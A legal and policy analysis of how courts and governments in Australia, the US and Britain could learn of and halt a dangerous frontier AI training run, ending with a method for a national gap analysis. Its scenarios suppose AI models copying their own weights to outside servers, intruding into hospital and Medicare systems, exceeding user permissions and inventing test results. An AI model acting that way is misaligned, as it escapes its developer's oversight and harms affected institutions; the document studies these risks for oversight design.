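A court can sometimes order a person to stop before they have harmed anyone. English and Australian lawyers call this a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction. The claimant generally has to show that serious harm is likely and imminent. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker asked an English court to stop a chemical works from piling waste beside the river that supplied his mill. The judge refused because the danger was some years away and the works might still prevent it, but left the paper maker free to return to court if the danger became imminent. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might not give as much warning as a chemical leak can.

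Lawsuits to prevent much larger harms have also failed. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An American appeal court ruled that a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. In Australia, eight children tried to stop the federal environment minister from approving a coal mine expansion that would add to climate change. In 2021 a judge found that the minister owed them a duty of care but refused to grant an injunction. The following year an appeal court held that there was no such duty.

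A claim against an AI developer could rest on better evidence than the collider case did, such as the company's own tests showing that a model could attack hospitals. It would still be difficult and expensive to bring. A person seeking an urgent order normally has to promise to cover the defendant's losses if the case later fails, and delaying a frontier training run could cost many millions of dollars.

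*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes legislation that would specify when courts should stop the development of high-risk AI systems. A claimant would then avoid much of the argument over how likely and how imminent the harm must be. But someone outside the company would still have to learn of the training run before it ended.

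## Government powers to learn of a danger and stop it

Unlike private claimants, some government officials can demand documents, enter a building or order work to stop without first going to court.

Suppose an official hears that a local developer is training a model that has twice tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. The developer doesn't plan to release the model, and training will finish in three weeks. Apart from reading any reports that frontier AI laws require, what could the government find out and do in that time?

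### Demanding information

Most regulators can demand information only to enforce their own laws, so a consumer regulator has no obvious reason to ask about a model with no customers. Australia's workplace safety regulators are better placed because they can require documents from anyone they reasonably believe can help them check compliance, and their inspectors can enter a workplace at any time without warning. If the duty to protect the public covers dangerous training runs, an inspector could be in the developer's office within days, but would need help to read the training logs.

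Two American powers let officials demand information without suspecting anyone. LawAI's 2024 survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the Federal Trade Commission can make companies hand over confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence.

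In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that appears to have relied on section 705. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. This is the closest the United States has come to a national duty to report unreleased models. But Smith, Stanley and colleagues pointed out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024) that companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a developer that ran no tests had no results to report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

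Lawyers disagree about whether a president could lawfully do this again. LawAI thought the public objections to Biden's order were weak, but accepted that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. Ball and Frazier (*Kicking the Tires*, 2026) argue that section 705 exists mainly to find weak points in supply chains, and that no part of the Act fits making a company submit a model for government vetting. Asking for test results is a much milder demand than taking the model, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

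Ball and Frazier would build on the voluntary testing that leading developers already allow at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They suggest two or three weeks of testing before a model's general release, which would give hospitals and local governments some time to fix their computers. But a company with no release planned would never reach the testing period.

### Breach notices and whistleblowers

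Breach notification laws mostly put the duty on the victim. Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to give notice when someone gets unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it if it seriously disrupts their own service, and within 72 hours for most lesser incidents. Neither duty would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion, because the portal wasn't OpenAI's, and Services Australia couldn't report an intrusion it hadn't noticed. The privacy rules often wouldn't cover the theft of a model's weights either, since weights are not in themselves personal information.

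Monday's tip could well have come from an employee. Australia's Corporations Act protects employees who report misconduct or a danger to the public to the corporate regulator, even if the company has broken no law. If the danger to health or safety is substantial and imminent, an employee who has already told a regulator can give written notice and then tell a journalist or a member of parliament. British law similarly protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

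American federal law has no equivalent general protection for private employees. It mostly protects reports about particular subjects, such as securities fraud, so an engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous training run may have to rely on state law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get access to a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that late could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

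The companies have since made limited voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six of them signed an accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

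Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

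METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic had looser terms on redaction, perhaps because the work began in August, before the October announcement. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government without such access would have struggled to learn what METR concluded about Anthropic's early warning threshold.

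Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its own access falls short. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff can examine at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning, with any further access left to OpenAI to decide.

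Transluce gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This is probably the most damaging restriction for risks that don't depend on how a model is used, because the public has no other way to learn about internal-only models.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying training, evaluations and internal deployment. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

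Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It is right that standards are missing, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also said. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

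Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. If they saw a model trying to copy itself to an outside server, they could warn the company and later publish a report, but they couldn't stop the training run. No general law requires them to tell a government what they saw.

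### Powers to stop a training run

The table shows the main powers that might help with Monday's tip. None of them mentions frontier models.

| Power | Legal test | Who decides | How fast | Could it halt the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace prohibition notice, Australia | Serious risk to someone's health or safety from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard | An inspector | The same day | Yes, if the danger is imminent |
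| Workplace prohibition notice, Britain | Risk of serious personal injury | An inspector | The same day | Yes, if the risk is real |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Australia | An actual or imminent incident affects critical infrastructure and could seriously harm the country | Home Affairs Minister | Hours or days | Only in some data centres |
| Defense Production Act, US | Necessary or appropriate to promote national defence | The President or an agency | Days | Perhaps, by diverting the computers |
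| Emergency economic powers, US | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | The President | Days | Only if the run has a foreign element |
| Export controls, US | National security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | At once, by letter | Not directly |
| Civil Contingencies Act, UK | An emergency is happening or about to happen, and other laws are too slow or weak | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | About a day | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time |
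| National Security and Investment Act, UK | A change of control may threaten national security | A Cabinet Office minister | Weeks, or sooner by interim order | Only in connection with a deal |

The most usable of these powers may be the workplace inspector's power to issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity until the inspector is satisfied that the risk has been dealt with. In Britain, an inspector can issue a notice even if the danger isn't imminent, and an appeal doesn't suspend it unless a tribunal orders it. But a tribunal can cancel a notice if later evidence shows there was no real risk, and inspectors who normally deal with hazards such as scaffolding may be reluctant to dispute a developer's experts about AI.

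Halting a training run by mistake would be costly but not ruinous, because the developer can save the model and resume training later. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a week's pause wastes about $34 million. A pause doesn't prevent anyone from copying or running the weights already saved, so an order would also have to specify who may do so.

### Critical infrastructure in Australia

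Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 allows stronger action, but according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), it covers AI infrastructure only if that infrastructure provides services to government or to other critical infrastructure. Under the statutory definition, coverage depends on what a data centre is wholly or primarily used for. A Sydney data centre that mainly hosts government records would probably qualify, while one that a developer built to train its own models would not.

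If an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can authorise directions for up to 20 days. The incident must pose a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and must be beyond what any existing regulatory system can deal with. Before ordering a company to act, the minister must also be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to fix the problem itself. For a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene as a last resort if the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister agree.

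Suppose the model in the tip had attacked a large Sydney hospital, which is critical infrastructure. The government's directions can extend to other assets in the industries the Act covers, probably including a commercial data centre where the developer rents computers. The government could then have the model shut down. But if the model has only tried to copy itself to an outside server, it hasn't affected any critical asset, so the government can't use this power.

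In 2024, Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* recommended extending the definition of critical data assets to AI systems, models and related infrastructure. The Strategist later proposed covering all AI infrastructure. The minister can already add assets by rule, but only if they are critical to the country. That test naturally describes things Australians depend on, such as a power station, whereas a model used only by its developer is dangerous for other reasons. Widening the definition would make it easier to require security for stored weights, but the government would still need an incident to use its strongest powers.

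### Emergency powers in the United States

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the Act lets the government make a company fill defence orders before others, which is routine. The government can also compel a company to accept new contracts, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities, as it did with aluminium and copper in the Korean War. LawAI suggests that officials could in theory allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety requirements, or order developers that don't meet them to put other work first. Either step might halt a training run, but it would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before.

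In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic give up limits on how the military could use its models (see also Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought a company facing such a demand would probably comply under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to block the demand temporarily, which a court can do within days. A developer told to stop training could do the same. The government's order would achieve more the longer the court took to decide, because the government in this example needs only three weeks.

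The developer would argue that a law about production can't be used to prevent production. LawAI found that argument legally dubious, but the government used Title I during the Covid-19 pandemic to increase production. Courts are also sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026.

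The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President investigate or prohibit transactions with a foreign element. It is poorly suited to an American company training its own model in Texas for its own staff, but would be more useful if a foreign company rented American computers to train one. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using the Act to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The Supreme Court's decision in early 2026 against most of President Trump's emergency tariffs suggests that judges won't interpret the Act broadly.

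Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to shut down AI development. In a declared emergency, the President can shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. LawAI says this could arguably include most of the computers used to build AI. But no president has used the power, and a court might well conclude that Congress meant devices such as radio beacons.

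Export controls work much faster. In August 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chip maker Nvidia a letter that required licences for certain sales to China and Russia from that day. Training a model isn't an export, so the department couldn't forbid it directly. But showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. If officials placed a model's weights under export controls, a developer with many foreign engineers might have to shut those engineers out of the project or wait for licences, which could slow training considerably. This would be a clumsy way to deal with a safety problem, because it would exclude people by nationality and leave American engineers free to continue.

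As customers, governments can also put pressure on a developer, but losing a customer doesn't oblige a company to stop training a model. LawAI expected courts to uphold safety conditions in federal AI contracts, although a developer could avoid them by giving up the contracts. On 27 February, after the dispute over military use, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and Trump told agencies to stop using its technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, doubted that the designation was lawful.

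### Emergency powers in Britain

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest power in the table. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, as well as war and terrorism that threaten its security. Emergency regulations can prohibit activities and allow property to be confiscated, so the government could use them to stop a training run and secure the weights. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and they lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. The British government didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. One report of a model trying to copy itself might not persuade ministers that a catastrophe was about to happen.

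The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is easier to use but applies only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset. Buyers must notify the government in advance of many acquisitions in certain sectors, including AI. An asset can include valuable information, such as a model's weights, so the minister could block their sale to a hostile buyer. But if a developer trains a model with its own money and keeps it, there is no acquisition for the minister to examine.

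### When the developer is abroad

If the official in the example works in Canberra and the developer is in California, the wording of Australian law is no longer the main difficulty. Countries often regulate foreign conduct that affects them at home. In 1945, Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law could apply to agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect American imports and did affect them. Australia's federal hacking offences likewise apply when the result of the conduct occurs in Australia. The location of OpenAI's computers was therefore not the obstacle to a prosecution over the Medicare portal.

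Jurisdiction based on effects has two weaknesses here. It is easiest to justify after an effect has occurred, but a training run can be dangerous before it has any effect. It also gives Australia no right to enforce its law in California. Since the *Lotus* case of 1927, the accepted rule has been that a state can't exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Australia could fine a foreign developer and collect from its Australian assets, or ask the United States to extradite an executive, but neither would happen within three weeks.

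Australia could set conditions on selling in its market that cover how a developer handles all its models, including those it never sells. Smith and colleagues noted that American companies could avoid the EU's rules by staying out of Europe, but thought large ones were unlikely to stay out permanently. Australia has less bargaining power than the EU because it has about 28 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million or so.

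Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, 2% of it in Australia. It would probably spend $50 million on safety reports to keep $1.2 billion of revenue. But if an Australian rule would delay its next model worldwide by two months and cost it $10 billion, the developer would probably leave the Australian market.

Hosting data centres gives a country more direct control. If the training run used computers in Melbourne, Australian officials could inspect the building and, with the right legal power, order the operator to shut them down. This helps explain why PM&C wants frontier companies to do more research and training in Australia. Hosting also brings some risk, because others may try to steal the model weights. The control may also be temporary, because a developer that expects an order to stop can move its next run elsewhere.

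### The duty not to harm other countries

International law puts some responsibility on the country where the training happens. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The duty is usually one of due diligence, which requires a government to take reasonable care but not to guarantee the result.

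In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what such care might involve. Its draft articles would have governments require prior authorisation for activities that risk significant harm across borders, assess the risk, and warn the countries that might be affected. The risks covered expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, which describes many fears about frontier AI. But the articles cover only activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences". An engineered virus would clearly qualify, a collapse of Australia's payment system probably wouldn't, and an attack on hospital computers would be disputed. Governments also disagree about how far the duty binds them when the harm travels through computer networks.

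The rule is also difficult to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have consented to its jurisdiction in some form, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. In 1973 Australia sued France over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued, but France carried out more tests that year. The court closed the case in 1974, after France announced it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

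### Why the gap depends on who hosts the developers

The police and courts of a country with frontier developers can reach those developers' offices, staff and many of their computers. The United States lacks a clear rule on when officials can demand to see an unreleased model or order its developer to stop training it. Congress could pass one without any other country's agreement. It may not want to, because the United States gets much of the profit and any military advantage from the technology, while Americans are only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would threaten.

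Australia could pass the same rule, but it has no frontier developer to apply it to. It also lacks information, because a warning sent to California's emergency office is confidential and Australia would hear of it only if American officials or the company chose to pass it on. Its other gaps are in the conditions it sets for its own market, its powers over its own data centres, and its protection of the systems a foreign model might attack. Even if Australia improved all of these, Americans would still decide whether to stop a training run in California, unless the two governments agreed otherwise.

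## How to carry out a national gap analysis

A gap analysis compares a set of defined risks with the laws and regulators that might address them. In 2025 Australia's government came under pressure to do one before making new rules for AI, and the Treasurer promised that it would. The reviews agencies had completed by the end of that year covered health care, medical products and consumer purchases, so they were little help with a model that its developer never releases.

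### Australia's dispute over what should come first

In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing and transparency. The part most relevant to risks that don't depend on how AI is used was its suggestion to treat every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as high risk, though the department had not yet chosen a threshold.

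In August 2025, the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), by the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until agencies had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The Commission thought that law written specifically for AI should be a last resort, because it could duplicate existing rules and create uncertainty that would put off investors. It later added that the threshold might cover everyday tools like ChatGPT, and that the guardrails regulated companies' processes instead of outcomes. The last objection is weak where the outcome might be a catastrophe, unless the law treats the risk itself as the outcome, as workplace safety law does.

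Business groups mostly supported the delay, while unions, child-safety groups and Good Ancestors were among those who disagreed. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia supported the gap analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails in the meantime. The Human Technology Institute suggested a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Productivity Commission replied that guardrails designed before the analysis could not take account of its findings. That is true, but a government can amend a rule later, and the Commission set no deadline for the reviews beyond "as soon as possible".

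On 21 August 2025, Treasurer Jim Chalmers told reporters that the government would do the gap analysis, which would show whether existing legislation could meet the government's objectives or whether Australia needed "one overarching bill" (Treasury, *Press conference, Canberra*, 2025). These two choices leave out many options in between, such as adding an event to a list of incidents that companies must report.

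The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported. The opposition's deputy leader, Ted O'Brien, complained that the plan contained no national regulatory gap analysis, according to Region (2025). The Productivity Commission's final report, released on 19 December according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, listed three completed reviews, by the health department, Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The central bank and the financial safety regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

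The Commission recommended the TGA's review as a template. The TGA examined one Act closely and sorted its findings by the kind of fix they needed, such as a change to the Act, a change to regulations or better guidance. It found the law largely suitable, but some definitions, including that of "manufacturer", were unclear. The review is a useful model for a regulator that already knows which products it is responsible for.

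The Commission's instructions for reviewers are less useful here. It wanted every review to start with how people use AI, then ask how much harm AI adds in a specific use and whether existing law covers that harm. Asking about added harm is sensible because it keeps reviewers from blaming AI for old problems, but a reviewer who starts with uses will probably never consider stolen model weights or a model still in training. The Commission also wanted agencies with expertise in each use to do the reviews, but no Australian agency regulates the training of frontier models.

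### What the Stress Test found

Good Ancestors published its *AI Legislation Stress Test* in August 2025, two days before Chalmers spoke. It asked 64 experts about five threats from general-purpose AI:

- **Unreliable agents** try to do what the user wants but do it badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- **Unauthorised agent actions** are competent but go beyond what the user allowed.
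- **Open-weight misuse** means removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities** means that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons such as pathogens.
- **Loss of control** could come about, for instance, through a model copying or improving itself.

The experts rated the government's current measures against each threat. They also estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be. Good Ancestors borrowed the method from Britain's national risk assessment. Moderate harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, significant harm at 41 deaths or $200 million, and severe harm at 201 deaths or $2 billion. Anything above 1,000 deaths or $20 billion is catastrophic.

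The fullest summary of the results is in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs. The figures below are percentages of experts.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm is likely (55% or more) | Harm would be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80 | 47 | 43 |
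| Open-weight misuse | 86 | 52 | 67 |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84 | 33 | 77 |
| Loss of control | 93 | 18 | 74 |

Summaries of the Stress Test differ on which threat came first because they rank the threats by different criteria. The experts thought unreliable agents and open-weight misuse were the most likely to cause harm. Loss of control had the worst score for current measures and the highest median severity, "catastrophic", which 54% of the experts chose. Their top policy priority, however, was access to dangerous capabilities. The Strategist put the likelihood of that threat at 40 to 50%, with severe harm, and that of losing control at 10 to 20%.

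The order of the two risks is hard to settle, even with a rough calculation. Using the middle of each range, dangerous capabilities have a 45% chance of killing 600 people and loss of control has a 15% chance of killing 1,000. The expected losses are 270 and 150 lives, so dangerous capabilities come first. But if loss of control would kill 10,000 people, its expected loss is 1,500 lives and the order reverses. The scale can't settle the order because its top category has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and human extinction get the same rating.

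### How much weight the survey can bear

The 10 to 20% figure is the estimated chance that loss of control causes at least moderate harm, which could mean nine deaths, or a $20 million cost and no deaths. The "catastrophic" rating is a separate estimate of how bad the harm would be if it happened. The expert who gave the median answer on likelihood may not have given the median answer on severity, so the two results don't amount to a 10 to 20% chance of a catastrophe.

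The Strategist used Britain's ratings to compare the likelihood and consequences of losing control of AI with those of a pandemic. Epidemiologists can base their estimates on several pandemics in the past century or so, but there is no record of AI systems escaping control and killing people. Two risks can therefore have the same rating even though the evidence for one is much better.

The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues. According to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), they came from leading universities, law firms and AI laboratories, but that description doesn't explain how Good Ancestors chose them. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and people who share its concerns were probably more willing to take part. With only 64 participants, each one counts for about 1.6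 percentage points, so the difference between 84% and 86% is about one person.

A larger survey suggests that others share this group's concern. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 international experts, collected by the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This supports the Stress Test's general level of alarm but is not evidence about whether Australian law is adequate.

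The Stress Test's main limit is that it records opinions rather than analysing statutes. The experts judged "current government measures", which include staffing and guidance as well as law. One expert might answer "inadequate" because no rule applies, and another because a regulator with ample powers never uses them. Only the first has found a gap in the law, but the survey counts both answers the same way. The press release nevertheless announced that experts had found current *laws* inadequate, and InnovationAus repeated the claim in its headline, *Gap analysis shows existing laws 'inadequate' for AI age*.

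The survey is much better for deciding which dangers deserve a legal analysis. Good Ancestors' example of unauthorised action was an agent that breaks into confidential databases to complete a market research request. Ten months later, an OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal while looking for a statistic. Good Ancestors had also warned that hacking offences might not apply to such a case.

### Step 1: choose the scenarios

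A reviewer needs scenarios specific enough that a lawyer can say on which day a duty began. "Loss of control" is too vague for that. It helps to sort the possibilities by the stage of development and the place:

- The stage can be training, testing, storing the weights or internal deployment.
- The place can be a developer and computers in Australia, a foreign developer renting Australian computers, or a developer and computers abroad with effects in Australia.

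That gives 12 combinations, and a reviewer might develop six of them in detail. Each scenario should state what the model did, who was affected, and what the developer knew and when. At least one should be a near miss, because scenarios in which someone has been hurt would not show which laws apply only after an injury. At least one should involve something other than misbehaviour by the model, such as the theft of its weights.

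Real incidents make good scenarios because they are hard to dismiss as science fiction. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* tests the EU's reporting rules against recent cases, including the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that breach to the EU's AI Office, but companies sometimes report incidents voluntarily, so a reviewer still has to check whether the law required the report.

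### Step 2: list the laws

The list of existing laws should include any law that prohibits the conduct, requires permission for it, makes somebody report it, lets an official intervene or makes somebody pay. Searching the statute book for "artificial intelligence" would miss nearly all of these laws. The list should also include state laws and unused powers to make regulations, because those powers might close a gap without a new Act.

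Foreign laws matter too if the developer is abroad, but the reviewer should list them separately because Australia can't amend them. The reviewer should also list proposals separately. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes a September 2026 consultation paper that suggests safety conditions for frontier AI training. These conditions shouldn't improve any score until Parliament makes them law.

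### Step 3: ask nine questions about each law

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Scope | Does the law cover AI models, or the developer's activity? |
| Trigger | Which event makes the duty apply, and on which date in the scenario does it happen? |
| Duty-holder | Who has to act, and can that person do anything about the risk? |
| Standard of care | What must they do, and could a court tell whether they had done it? |
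| Information | How would an official find out, and how soon? |
| Power to stop | Can anyone order a halt, and what must they prove first? |
| Sanction | Does breaking the law cost more than the company gains by breaking it? |
| Reach abroad | Does the law apply to conduct overseas, and can anyone enforce it there? |
| Responsible body | Which office would act, and does it accept that this is its job? |

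The question of who holds the duty matters because a law can place it on someone who has no power to fix the problem. A hospital can improve its passwords, for example, but it can't inspect a developer's training run in California. Greg Sadler, the Stress Test's lead author, compared making Australian businesses answer for flaws inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

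Reviewers should also check that whoever has the power to act would have the information needed to use it. In 2026 the Australian government consulted on letting a minister restrict risky vendors and products across a whole class of critical infrastructure. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supported the idea but argued that the minister couldn't judge the risk of an AI model without test results and incident reports from its developer. Australia already collects such reports in other industries, including aviation, where airlines must notify the transport safety bureau of serious incidents.

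Reviewers can shorten a gap analysis by asking about scope and trigger first. Six scenarios and 30 laws make 180 pairs, and nine questions about each pair would need 1,620 answers. If two-thirds of the pairs fail on scope or trigger, only 60 are left for the other seven questions, and the total falls to 780 answers. A small team of lawyers could probably do that in a few months, so there is less reason to delay other work until every agency has finished a full review.

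### Step 4: grade the answers

Four grades are probably enough. The grade is *strong* if a law does well on all nine questions, and *partial* if it deals with only some of the problem, such as getting information to an official. It is *uncertain* if informed lawyers would disagree about whether the law applies, and *none* if the law clearly doesn't apply.

The reviewer shouldn't average the nine answers, because one bad answer can leave a gap even if the others are good. A law with a broad scope, a heavy penalty and a capable regulator doesn't apply before a release if its trigger is a sale. Small doubts also add up. If a lawyer is 90% sure of a good answer to each question, and the answers are independent, the chance that all nine are good is 0.9^9, or about 39%. In practice the doubts often overlap, so the true figure may be higher, but probably still well below 90%.

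Reviewers should give the basis for each grade. A court decision on similar facts is better evidence than the wording of a statute, and both are better than an analogy with trucks or cooling towers. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says that courts have had almost no AI test cases in crucial areas such as negligence and consumer law, so many grades will have to be "uncertain".

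Two partial laws can sometimes be as effective as one strong law. If a whistleblower statute leads someone to report a danger and a workplace inspector can halt it, the two together may be enough. The reviewer has to check that the information can lawfully reach the inspector, and that it would arrive in time.

### Step 5: test the grades on people

A grade that only one lawyer has assigned is provisional. A second lawyer can test it by arguing the developer's side, as a real developer's lawyer would. If the second lawyer finds a respectable argument that the law doesn't apply, the grade drops to "uncertain".

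Regulators should then work through the scenario under a time limit. The reviewer gives an agency the facts as they would arrive, perhaps in a vague email in the middle of the night, and asks it to draft the notice it would send. An agency that has called its powers ample may find that it can't name the section of law it would rely on. The Medicare incident suggests that this exercise is worth doing, since agencies had designed their procedures for malicious attacks.

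The health, consumer and workplace regulators can each assess their own laws, but someone has to read all the assessments together. A central department could run the review with outside lawyers, and the AI Safety Institute could supply the technical facts. The government should publish the result, except for details that would help an attacker, so that people who disagree with a grade can explain why.

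### A worked scenario

A company in California is training a model for its own engineers and will never release it. On 1 March, during a test, the model enters a large Sydney hospital's network and changes some settings. The hospital does not notice, and nobody is hurt. The company discovers the intrusion on 20 March but keeps training the model until 30 March.

| Law | Does it bind the developer? | Would Australian officials hear by 30 March? | Could they stop the training? | Grade |
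|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking offences | They extend abroad, but nobody intended the access | No | No | None |
| Workplace duty to protect the public | Doubtful, because the work is in California | No | No | Uncertain |
| Consumer law | No, because nobody supplied the model | No | No | None |
| Critical infrastructure law | No, but it binds the hospital | Only if the hospital notices | No, but they could help defend the hospital | Partial |
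| Negligence | Probably, once somebody suffers harm | No | No | Partial |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, since nobody is hurt and reports go to California | No | Partial |

Of the six laws relevant enough to list, three would help somewhat, but none would ensure that Australia learned about the intrusion or let it stop the training. The government could improve its chances of learning about intrusions, for example by requiring incident reports from any developer that sells other models in Australia. Stopping the training depends mostly on the United States. The proposed power over risky vendors wouldn't help, because the hospital bought nothing from this company.

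Changing one fact at a time shows which trigger matters:

- If the computers were in Melbourne, a workplace inspector could order a halt, provided that somebody told the inspector and the danger was immediate or imminent.
- If a patient had been injured, the developer might have to report the incident in California, and the patient could sue.
- If thieves had copied the model's weights on 1 March and not yet used them, no Australian system would have been affected, and nearly every grade in the table would fall to "none".

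The last change matters most, because the stolen model could later do far more harm than the original intrusion.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to list laws without checking what triggers each one. A government fact sheet might correctly list privacy, consumer, criminal and workplace law as applying to AI. In the hospital scenario, that list would reassure readers even though no official could have stopped the run. The National AI Plan called the laws "technology-neutral", but a neutral law can still apply too late.

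The opposite error is to look only for statutes about AI and so report gaps that general law already covers. New legislation might then repeat the general workplace duty to protect the public and still not require anyone to report a dangerous training run.

Combining reviews by individual agencies can also mislead. The TGA may be right that its Act suits medical AI, and Treasury may be right about consumer law, but neither review is evidence about whether existing law covers frontier training.

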